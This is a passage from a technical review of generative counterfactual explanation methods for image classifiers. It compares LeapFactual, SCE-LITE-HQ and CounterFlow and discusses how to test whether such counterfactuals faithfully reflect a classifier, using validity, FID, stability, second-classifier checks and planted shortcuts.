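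LeapFactual also handles large images if their codes are compact. Cao and colleagues tested it on StyleGAN3 faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using CLIP, a model that matches images to text, instead of a person to judge whether the faces were smiling. Of 1,024 faces, 70.6% had the intended label after 5 partial moves and 99.3% after 20. Training the flow takes much more computation when the codes have many dimensions, as in diffusion models.

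The flow learns what images with a given label look like, so it may change features that the classifier ignores, the same drawback that appeared in Joshi and colleagues' hair-colour test. The second stage adds to this problem because it continues after the classifier's answer has changed. However, Cao and colleagues found the second stage's counterfactuals useful as training data. When they trained a galaxy classifier on a fifth of the available images, adding these counterfactuals raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding ordinary counterfactuals lowered it to 79.7%.

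*SCE-LITE-HQ* (March 2026) still uses gradients, but not those of the original classifier. The method trains a smoothed copy to imitate the classifier's outputs, partly through adversarial training, and uses the copy to guide Stable Diffusion 3, which is itself a flow model. At each step, it estimates the finished code as

$$\hat{z}_0 = z_t - t\,v(z_t, t)$$

where $v$ is the learned velocity and $t = 1$ is pure noise. It takes the copy's gradient at $\hat{z}_0$, which avoids backpropagating through the whole generation process as ACE does. No one has to train an image generator for each dataset, and the method works on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

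The paper tested the copy's gradients on a ResNet-18 that recognises blond hair in CelebA. When the search used the original classifier's gradients, 44.4% of the images that changed that classifier's answer also changed the answer of a smoothed classifier. With the copy's gradients, 86.7% did. But the test favours the copy, because the smoothed classifier used for scoring was trained in much the same way. Averaging the original classifier's gradient over several noisy versions of the image already gave 80.0%, without training a copy.

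On the CelebA smile task, 71.0% of SCE-LITE-HQ's images changed the smoothed classifier's answer, compared with 96.0% for ACE. Every SCE-LITE-HQ image that changed the original classifier's answer also changed the smoothed classifier's, so if both results cover the same images, at most 71.0% changed the original's answer. SCE-LITE-HQ's main advantages are therefore image size and not having to train a generator, rather than reliability.

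*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, October 2026) uses the classifier's gradient only during training, not when making a counterfactual. It carries an image from one class to another in pixel space, without passing through noise. During training, it pairs each image with the most similar image of the target class in a small random batch, comparing images by their autoencoder codes. The training loss adds a penalty to the usual flow-matching loss if the classifier does not recognise the target class near the end of the route. To make a counterfactual, the program takes the image's current class from the classifier and the target class from the user, then follows the learned velocity for 40 steps.

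CounterFlow reached the target class for 99.6% of handwritten digits and 100.0% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, C3LT, an older GAN-based method, reached 99.0% and needed more than twice as many arithmetic operations per image as CounterFlow. FastDiME, a diffusion method, reached 16% and needed about 900 times as much computation as CounterFlow. On the digits, LeapFactual's images stayed closer to the original class but looked less like the target class.

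These images are small, at most 32 by 32 pixels, and CounterFlow needs new training for each classifier. Sevellec and colleagues describe its changes as minimal, but in most of their examples the classifier's prediction changed early on the route. The remaining steps improved the picture by making it more typical of its new class, but they were not needed to change the prediction.

### Choosing a method

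None of these methods guarantees a flip, so users should save the finished image and run it through the original classifier. The flip rates below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Gradients of the explained classifier | Extra models and data | Computation | Flip rates in tests | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVCE | Yes, and the classifier must be robust | Adversarial training of the classifier | No generative model to run | 84% on ImageNet (robust ResNet-50) | Does not explain an ordinary classifier |
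| ACE | Yes | Diffusion model for similar images | 184 seconds per image (RTX 3090) | 47% to 97% on ImageNet pairs | Often fails on complex photographs |
| DVCE | Yes | Diffusion model and a robust classifier for similar data | 53 seconds per image (RTX 3090) | 84% on ImageNet | May show what the robust helper uses |
| LDCE | Yes | General pretrained model, a few examples for tuning | 39 seconds per image (RTX 3090) | 83% to 84% on ImageNet | The filter can hide shortcuts |
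| ECED | Yes | General pretrained model, fine-tuned for faces | 150 seconds per image (A100) | 98.5% to 100% on ImageNet pairs | Cannot show evidence outside the heat map |
| CECAS | Yes | Diffusion model, labelled data to separate features | Two filtered attacks per image | 96% to 98% on CelebA-HQ | Suppresses shortcuts the classifier uses |
| LeapFactual | No, only its answers | Generative model, images labelled by the classifier | Train a flow once, then repeated moves | 99% on digits and faces | May change features that merely go with the label |
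| SCE-LITE-HQ | No, uses a copy's gradients | General pretrained model, images to train the copy | Train a copy once, then one guided generation | At most 71% on CelebA smiles | May follow the copy instead of the original |
| CounterFlow | Only in training | Autoencoder, images labelled by the classifier | Train a flow once, then 40 steps | 99.6% to 100% on tiny images | Changes more than the flip requires |

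## Testing whether a counterfactual explains the classifier

A counterfactual can change the classifier's prediction and look natural without showing why the prediction changed. The generative model may have caused some of the differences between the original and the counterfactual, or the classifier may have responded to a detail that a viewer doesn't notice.

### The reconstruction check

A latent search starts from a decoded copy of the image, which the classifier may label differently from the original before the search changes anything. A tester checks for this by encoding and decoding every image and running the results through the classifier.

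Suppose 8 of 100 images change class when they are only encoded and decoded, and 95, including those 8, have changed class after the search. The search then changed the class of 87 of the other 92 images, or 94.6%. This is almost the same as the raw figure of 95%, but the tester should still discard the 8 images because reconstruction errors changed their class.

The correction can also be large. If reconstruction alone flips the classifier's label on 30 of 100 images, and 40 are flipped after the search, including those 30, then the search flipped only 10 of the other 70, or 14% rather than 40%. The search by Goldwasser and Hooker returns the reconstruction unaltered if its score already meets the target, so it can return a pure reconstruction error as an explanation.

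### Validity, distance and sparsity

With more than two classes, validity (the flip rate) depends on whether any change of class counts or only a change to the intended class. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tried to move photographs into chosen ImageNet classes. For SimCLR, a network pretrained without labels, 45% reached the chosen class, almost none kept the original one, and more than half ended up in some other class. The validity formula in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) counts any change of class, so it would give SimCLR a validity close to 100%.

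Distance measures how much of the original image a counterfactual preserves. Besides the pixel norms, many researchers use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a trained network responds to matching patches of two images. It agrees better with human perception than pixel distances do. But an adversarial change can score well on any distance because such changes are small.

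Hvilshøj and colleagues showed this with three methods on handwritten digits and on CelebA-HQ faces, where the task was to add or remove makeup. The distance in the table is the sum of the Manhattan and Euclidean distances. The agreement column gives the share of valid counterfactuals on which a separately trained classifier agreed with the one being explained.

| Method | Digits: distance | Digits: FID | Digits: agreement | Faces: distance | Faces: FID | Faces: agreement |
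| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter's search | 16.1 | 50.2 | 73.4% | 147 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Prototype | 42.8 | 308.4 | 37.7% | 344 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| Invertible network | 99.2 | 90.7 | 93.1% | 684 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

Wachter's search made the smallest changes, but its digits were hard to recognise as members of the new class. The invertible network made the largest changes and the most readable digits. It had an advantage, though, because it was both classifier and generator and so explained its own classifications, while the other two methods explained an ordinary convolutional network.

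A sparse explanation changes few features, such as facial attributes, which makes it easier to read. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, prefer sparsity to a small distance, giving the example of a face already on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a mixture of unrelated pixels would be enough to change the classifier's answer, but the viewer learns more from a clear change to the mouth.

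A sparse explanation can also be incomplete. In another of their examples, a classifier stops labeling a person as blond if the hair gets darker or if the person grows a beard. A counterfactual that only darkens the hair is valid and sparse, but it does not show that a beard has the same effect. Their method, SCE, therefore blocks the earlier change and searches for a different one.

### Realism and the Fréchet Inception Distance

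FID compares two sets of images by the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of their network features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the originals, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2 in the counterfactuals, the FID is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

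FID does not compare a counterfactual with its own original. A program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph of the target class would have an excellent FID and, with an accurate classifier, high validity. The split version, sFID, has the same weakness. Wachter's search had a better FID than the invertible network on the digits above, but a worse one on the faces.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable because they depend on the network and layer used to compute them. Väth and colleagues used 64 features from Inception v3 and got average scores between 0.8 and 3.2. Hvilshøj and colleagues used 256 features from a small network of their own and got scores between 98 and 484 on faces.

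Two older measures, IM1 and IM2, use autoencoders. IM1 divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the original class. IM2 measures how much the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction differs from that of an autoencoder trained on all classes, relative to the total brightness of the image. Lower scores are better for both. Hvilshøj and colleagues found an almost black image with a better IM2 score than a legible 8, probably because an image with so little in it is easy to reconstruct. On faces, IM1 barely distinguished the three methods, with values between 0.98 and 1.03 for all of them.

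### Stability

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stability under small changes to the input from stability when the model is retrained. If two nearly identical loan applicants receive very different advice, or if the advice stops working after routine retraining, the advice may have depended on an accident of the model or the search.

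Their method, LAPACE, moves an image's code $z_x$ in a straight line towards a fixed centre $z_c$ of the target class:

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_x + \tau\,z_c$$

For example, two 4s might have the one-number codes −1.5 and −1.3, with the centre for 9s at 2. Halfway to the centre, their codes are 0.25 and 0.35, so the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1. At the end both codes are 2, and LAPACE returns exactly the same 9 for both.

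Jiang and colleagues call this perfect robustness to input changes. It follows from the fixed end points, so it would hold whatever the classifier had learned about these two 4s. High stability can even be a bad sign. If a classifier's answers change erratically between similar images, a faithful explanation should change too, and a stable one hides the erratic behavior.

In 2024, Kirilenko and colleagues still considered it an open question whether generative counterfactuals are generally stable. They cite work on tabular data in which slight changes to the input drastically altered the counterfactual.

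### How a realistic generator can hide a fault

Fidelity, or how accurately the explanation reflects what the classifier relied on, is harder to measure than any of these, and a good generator can reduce it.

Suppose a smile classifier's score is $m + 5w - 1$, where $m$ is the width of the smile and $w$ is the opacity of a watermark in the corner. Both start at 0, and a positive score means "smiling". The smallest change that reaches the boundary raises the watermark's opacity to 0.2. A decoder trained on faces without watermarks can't produce one, so a latent search has to raise $m$ to 1 instead, which gives a realistic smile. This counterfactual correctly shows that the classifier responds to smiles, but not that it is five times as sensitive to the watermark.

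The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows both kinds of picture for a smile classifier. One counterfactual changes the mouth, while the other leaves the mouth as it was and makes the watermark more opaque. The study calls the second a "false" counterfactual because the feature that defines the class has not changed, but someone looking for faults in the classifier would learn more from it than from the first.

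Bender and colleagues also prefer a crude image that clearly shows the features the classifier uses to a polished one that doesn't. They still count realism as part of fidelity, because the change must be one that could plausibly occur, and the classifier must respond *strongly* to it. The second requirement matters because an image on the data manifold can still be an adversarial example. Suppose a slider widens a smile from 0 to 1, and the face looks realistic at every setting. The classifier outputs "smiling" above 0.6, and also in a narrow band from 0.20 to 0.21. A search that starts at 0 and moves in small steps will stop at 0.20, with the mouth barely changed. Moving the slider just past 0.21 reverses the classification, which shows that the result at 0.20 was an accident.

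SCE avoids such bands by following the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, and it stops only when the original classifier's prediction has changed. Smoothing may also remove narrow sensitivities that a tester would want to know about.

### Plausible or faithful: ECCCo

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object to leaving realism to a separate generator, because the explanation then depends partly on what the generator has learned. They used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier was highly confident of "7" each time, so validity gives no reason to prefer any of the results. But one image was almost identical to the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and the one from REVISE, which searches a latent space, looked much more like a 7.

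Their alternative is to ask what the classifier itself treats as typical of the target class. They define the energy of an image $x$ for class $y$ as the negative of that class's score, $\mathcal{E}(x|y) = -z_y(x)$. Starting from random values, they draw samples by repeatedly lowering the energy and adding noise $r_j$, with step size $s$:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{s^2}{2}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{E}(x_j|y) + s\,r_j$$

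They measure what they call "faithfulness" by a counterfactual's average distance to these samples, and realism by its average distance to real examples of the target class. Smaller distances mean greater faithfulness and realism. They use "fidelity" for agreement with the classifier's answer, which every valid counterfactual has.

Their method, ECCCo, minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}(x'|y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

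where $\Omega$ penalises points at which several labels remain credible. No separate generator is involved. The table gives results on California Housing, a dataset of house prices, for an ordinary ensemble of networks and for one also trained to generate data. Lower is better in both columns.

| Ensemble | Method | Distance to the model's samples | Distance to real examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
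| Ordinary | Wachter's search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also generates data | Wachter's search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also generates data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also generates data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary ensemble, REVISE gave by far the most realistic counterfactuals, while ECCCo's were the least realistic but the closest to what the ensemble had learned. For the ensemble that had learned the data well, this conflict between realism and faithfulness almost disappeared, and REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo by this measure. A separate generator is therefore most misleading when the classifier is poor, which is when people most need an accurate explanation.

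The measure favours ECCCo because ECCCo lowers the same energy that defines the samples. On images, its advantage was tiny. For a simple digit classifier, the distance to the model's samples was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter's search and 0.248 for REVISE. For a convolutional network, the three distances were within 0.001 of each other. The samples also show only what kind of input gets a high score, not which features determined how a particular image was classified.

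### Changing the classifier instead

If faithful explanations of a classifier look implausible, one response is to retrain the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals during training. The training loss lowers the energy of real examples of the target class and raises the energy of the counterfactuals until the two become hard to tell apart. Unfinished counterfactuals whose largest change is below a set limit serve as adversarial examples, and the classifier learns to keep its original answer on them.

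They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets, generating most of the counterfactuals with ECCCo. The counterfactuals' average distance to real examples fell by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and did not change significantly on the fourth. On handwritten digits it fell by 6%. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, gave a 70% increase in implausibility on the digits, but its standard error was 218 percentage points, so the result does not show whether implausibility rose or fell. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks improved greatly.

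Some explanations became harder to find: validity fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on a credit-card dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches can raise validity, and that training had stopped small, implausible changes to the input from changing the classifier's answer.

REVISE worked less well than ECCCo as the source of training counterfactuals. This fits the earlier argument, because when the generator already makes a counterfactual look realistic, training on it corrects little in the classifier. As with adversarial training, the resulting explanations don't apply to the original classifier.

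### Asking a second classifier

Another test is to run the finished counterfactual through a classifier that played no part in making it. Väth and colleagues did this for DVCE, with and without its robust helper classifier. For each explained network, they altered 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, using a closely related class as the target, such as leopard for photographs of cheetahs. They then counted how often each of several other networks assigned the altered images to the target class. The table gives the range over those networks.

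| Explained network | Validity, with helper | Others say target class | Validity, no helper | Others say target class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UNet encoder | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| Random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

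Väth and colleagues conclude that without the helper, the method mostly produces adversarial examples, and that the helper is critical for avoiding them. The results for the network with random weights suggest a less favourable reading. That network had learned nothing to explain, yet with the helper, the other networks still placed 14% to 23% of the images generated for it in the target class. The helper must have drawn the features they recognised. It may also have raised agreement for the trained networks by adding features that those networks don't use, in which case images can score higher on the second-classifier test while being less faithful to the classifier they are meant to explain.

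Running diffusion with the random network and no helper tests whether reconstruction alone changes an image's class. Adding noise and removing it, with only meaningless guidance, moved at most 4% of images into the target class.

If an image flips the predictions of two classifiers, this suggests that it has gained a real feature of the new class. But both networks may have learned the same shortcut from the same training data, and some adversarial changes transfer between models. If only the explained classifier flips, the change may be adversarial noise, the second classifier may be wrong, or the first may have a quirk of its own, which an explanation should show. If 95 of 100 images flip the first classifier and 40 of those also flip the second, the number of flips due to each cause can't be determined from these counts.

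The rate also depends on which model scores the counterfactuals. AlexNet classifies only 63% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so it would reject many photographs of real leopards. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digit counterfactuals from Wachter's search with two models trained on differently scaled pixels, and agreement was 73% with one and 48% with the other.

Two further measurements would make the rate easier to interpret. The judge's accuracy on real images of the target class is a rough upper limit on the rate. The rate at which ordinary pixel attacks on the explained classifier also fool the judge indicates how often the two classifiers could agree just because attacks transfer between them. People can then inspect the images on which the classifiers disagree.

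### Which change flipped the answer

Attribute-change scores, such as those of Goldwasser and Hooker, measure how much an attribute such as lipstick or hair colour differs between the original and the counterfactual. Hvilshøj and colleagues' Label Variation Score similarly measures the difference between an attribute classifier's predicted probabilities for the two images, but not its direction. Neither score measures how the explained classifier responds to any single attribute, so neither can separate the attributes that classifier relies on from those the generator tends to change.

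We can test directly whether a counterfactual explains the classifier by reverting one attribute at a time. Suppose a counterfactual smooths the skin, darkens the hair and adds lipstick. Each attribute goes from 0 to 1, so all three have an attribute-change score of 1. The age classifier's score is $-1 + 1.6\,(\text{skin}) + 1.2\,(\text{hair})$, where a positive score means "young".

| Attribute | Score after reverting it alone | Score after adding it alone to the original |
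| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth skin | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Dark hair | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lipstick | 1.8 | −1.0 |

The full counterfactual scores 1.8. Reverting the lipstick doesn't change the score, so the lipstick played no part in the flip. Reverting only the skin or only the hair lowers the score, but the answer stays "young" because either change is enough without the other. A tester who recorded only the answers would conclude that no attribute mattered. The tester can avoid this mistake by recording the scores and also adding each change alone to the original.

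The test needs an editing tool that changes one attribute without changing the others, and face generators often fail to do this. The test also misses changes that nobody has labelled, such as hair length in CelebA, though for these a tester can paste regions of the original image back instead. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest restricting every search step to labelled attributes, so that the scores would account for the whole change. This would make the explanation easier to check but would prevent the search from revealing an unlabelled shortcut.

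*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) applies the direct test. It ranks separate image features by whether editing them flips the real classifier's prediction. For a classifier of freight cars, the highest-ranked features outside the vehicle were rail tracks, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti. Earlier researchers had reported the graffiti shortcut, which lends some support to the ranking. The tracks were a new finding. After the shortcut was corrected, average accuracy across the groups used to test for tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

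### Planting a shortcut

For most classifiers, nobody knows the right explanation, so an experimenter can plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the counterfactuals reveal it.

Hvilshøj and colleagues used FakeMNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a random label and ten pixels in the top left corner encode that label. The digit's shape doesn't help predict the label, so an ideal counterfactual changes only the corner. The invertible network's counterfactuals were all valid and changed only the corner, and a separate digit classifier's predictions stayed the same. Wachter's search produced valid counterfactuals in 68% of cases and Prototype in 84%, and both also altered the digits.

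Those two methods may not have failed, because the planted pattern determines what the data contain, not necessarily what the classifier learned. If the convolutional network's output depended on stray pixels in the digit, a counterfactual that changed those pixels explained the network correctly. Before counting the result as a failure, the experimenter should check that the classifier learned the planted pattern by editing the corner and the digit separately and recording the classifier's outputs.

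Planting a bias in a classifier can also show how much an explanation understates that bias, as in the test of DiVE described earlier. Explaining an unbiased classifier through the same generator, as in the xGEMs experiment, helps separate the classifier's biases from the generator's.

### Tests with people

Explanations are meant to help people, but there is little evidence on whether counterfactual images do. In the 20-person study of DVCE and SVCE, participants judged only whether the changes were meaningful. A person can find a change meaningful, as they would the smile in the watermark example, and still be wrong about what the classifier uses.

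Kirilenko and colleagues report that counterfactuals that meet the theoretical criteria have had inconsistent effects on users' trust and understanding. Increasing trust is also a poor goal on its own, because a good explanation of a bad classifier should reduce trust.

A stronger design would be to train a classifier with a planted shortcut, show its counterfactuals to one group of people and only its answers to another, and ask both groups to predict its answers on new images. Some of those images should have the shortcut without the real feature, or the reverse, such as serious faces with a watermark. If the group that saw the counterfactuals predicts these no better than the other group, the counterfactuals have not conveyed the shortcut.

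### How a current paper evaluates: PLACE

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) introduce PLACE in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*. PLACE searches an autoencoder's latent codes and uses a normalizing flow to estimate how probable each code is for the target class. Its loss sums terms for the classifier's output, distance in latent space, LPIPS and the flow's log density. They compared it with REVISE and with CLARITY, a method that trains several classifiers on the latent codes. The table gives their results for smiles on CelebA. Higher is better for log density, and lower is better for the other three measures.

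| Method | Validity | LPIPS | FID | Euclidean distance | Log density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLARITY | 100% | 0.244 | 105.0 | 79.0 | −2,210 |
| REVISE | 100% | 0.952 | 442.7 | 265.4 | −1,909 |
| PLACE | 100% | 0.210 | 124.3 | 92.7 | −1,951 |

Validity doesn't distinguish the methods. PLACE has the best LPIPS, but its search minimises LPIPS directly. REVISE has a higher log density than PLACE, even though the log density comes from the same flow that guides PLACE's search. REVISE also has by far the worst FID and LPIPS, so a code with high probability under the flow can still decode to a poor image. On handwritten digits, PLACE has the best log density, at −120.7 compared with −134.1 and −135.7, but its distance is slightly larger.

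Lenkiewicz and colleagues recommend PLACE for safety-critical uses that need trustworthy explanations. They measured validity, closeness and realism, but they don't report how many faces change class on reconstruction, whether a second classifier agrees, or whether the method finds a planted shortcut. They also ran no test with users. They write that requiring a target probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5 makes the flips stable under small perturbations, but they did not perturb the images to check.
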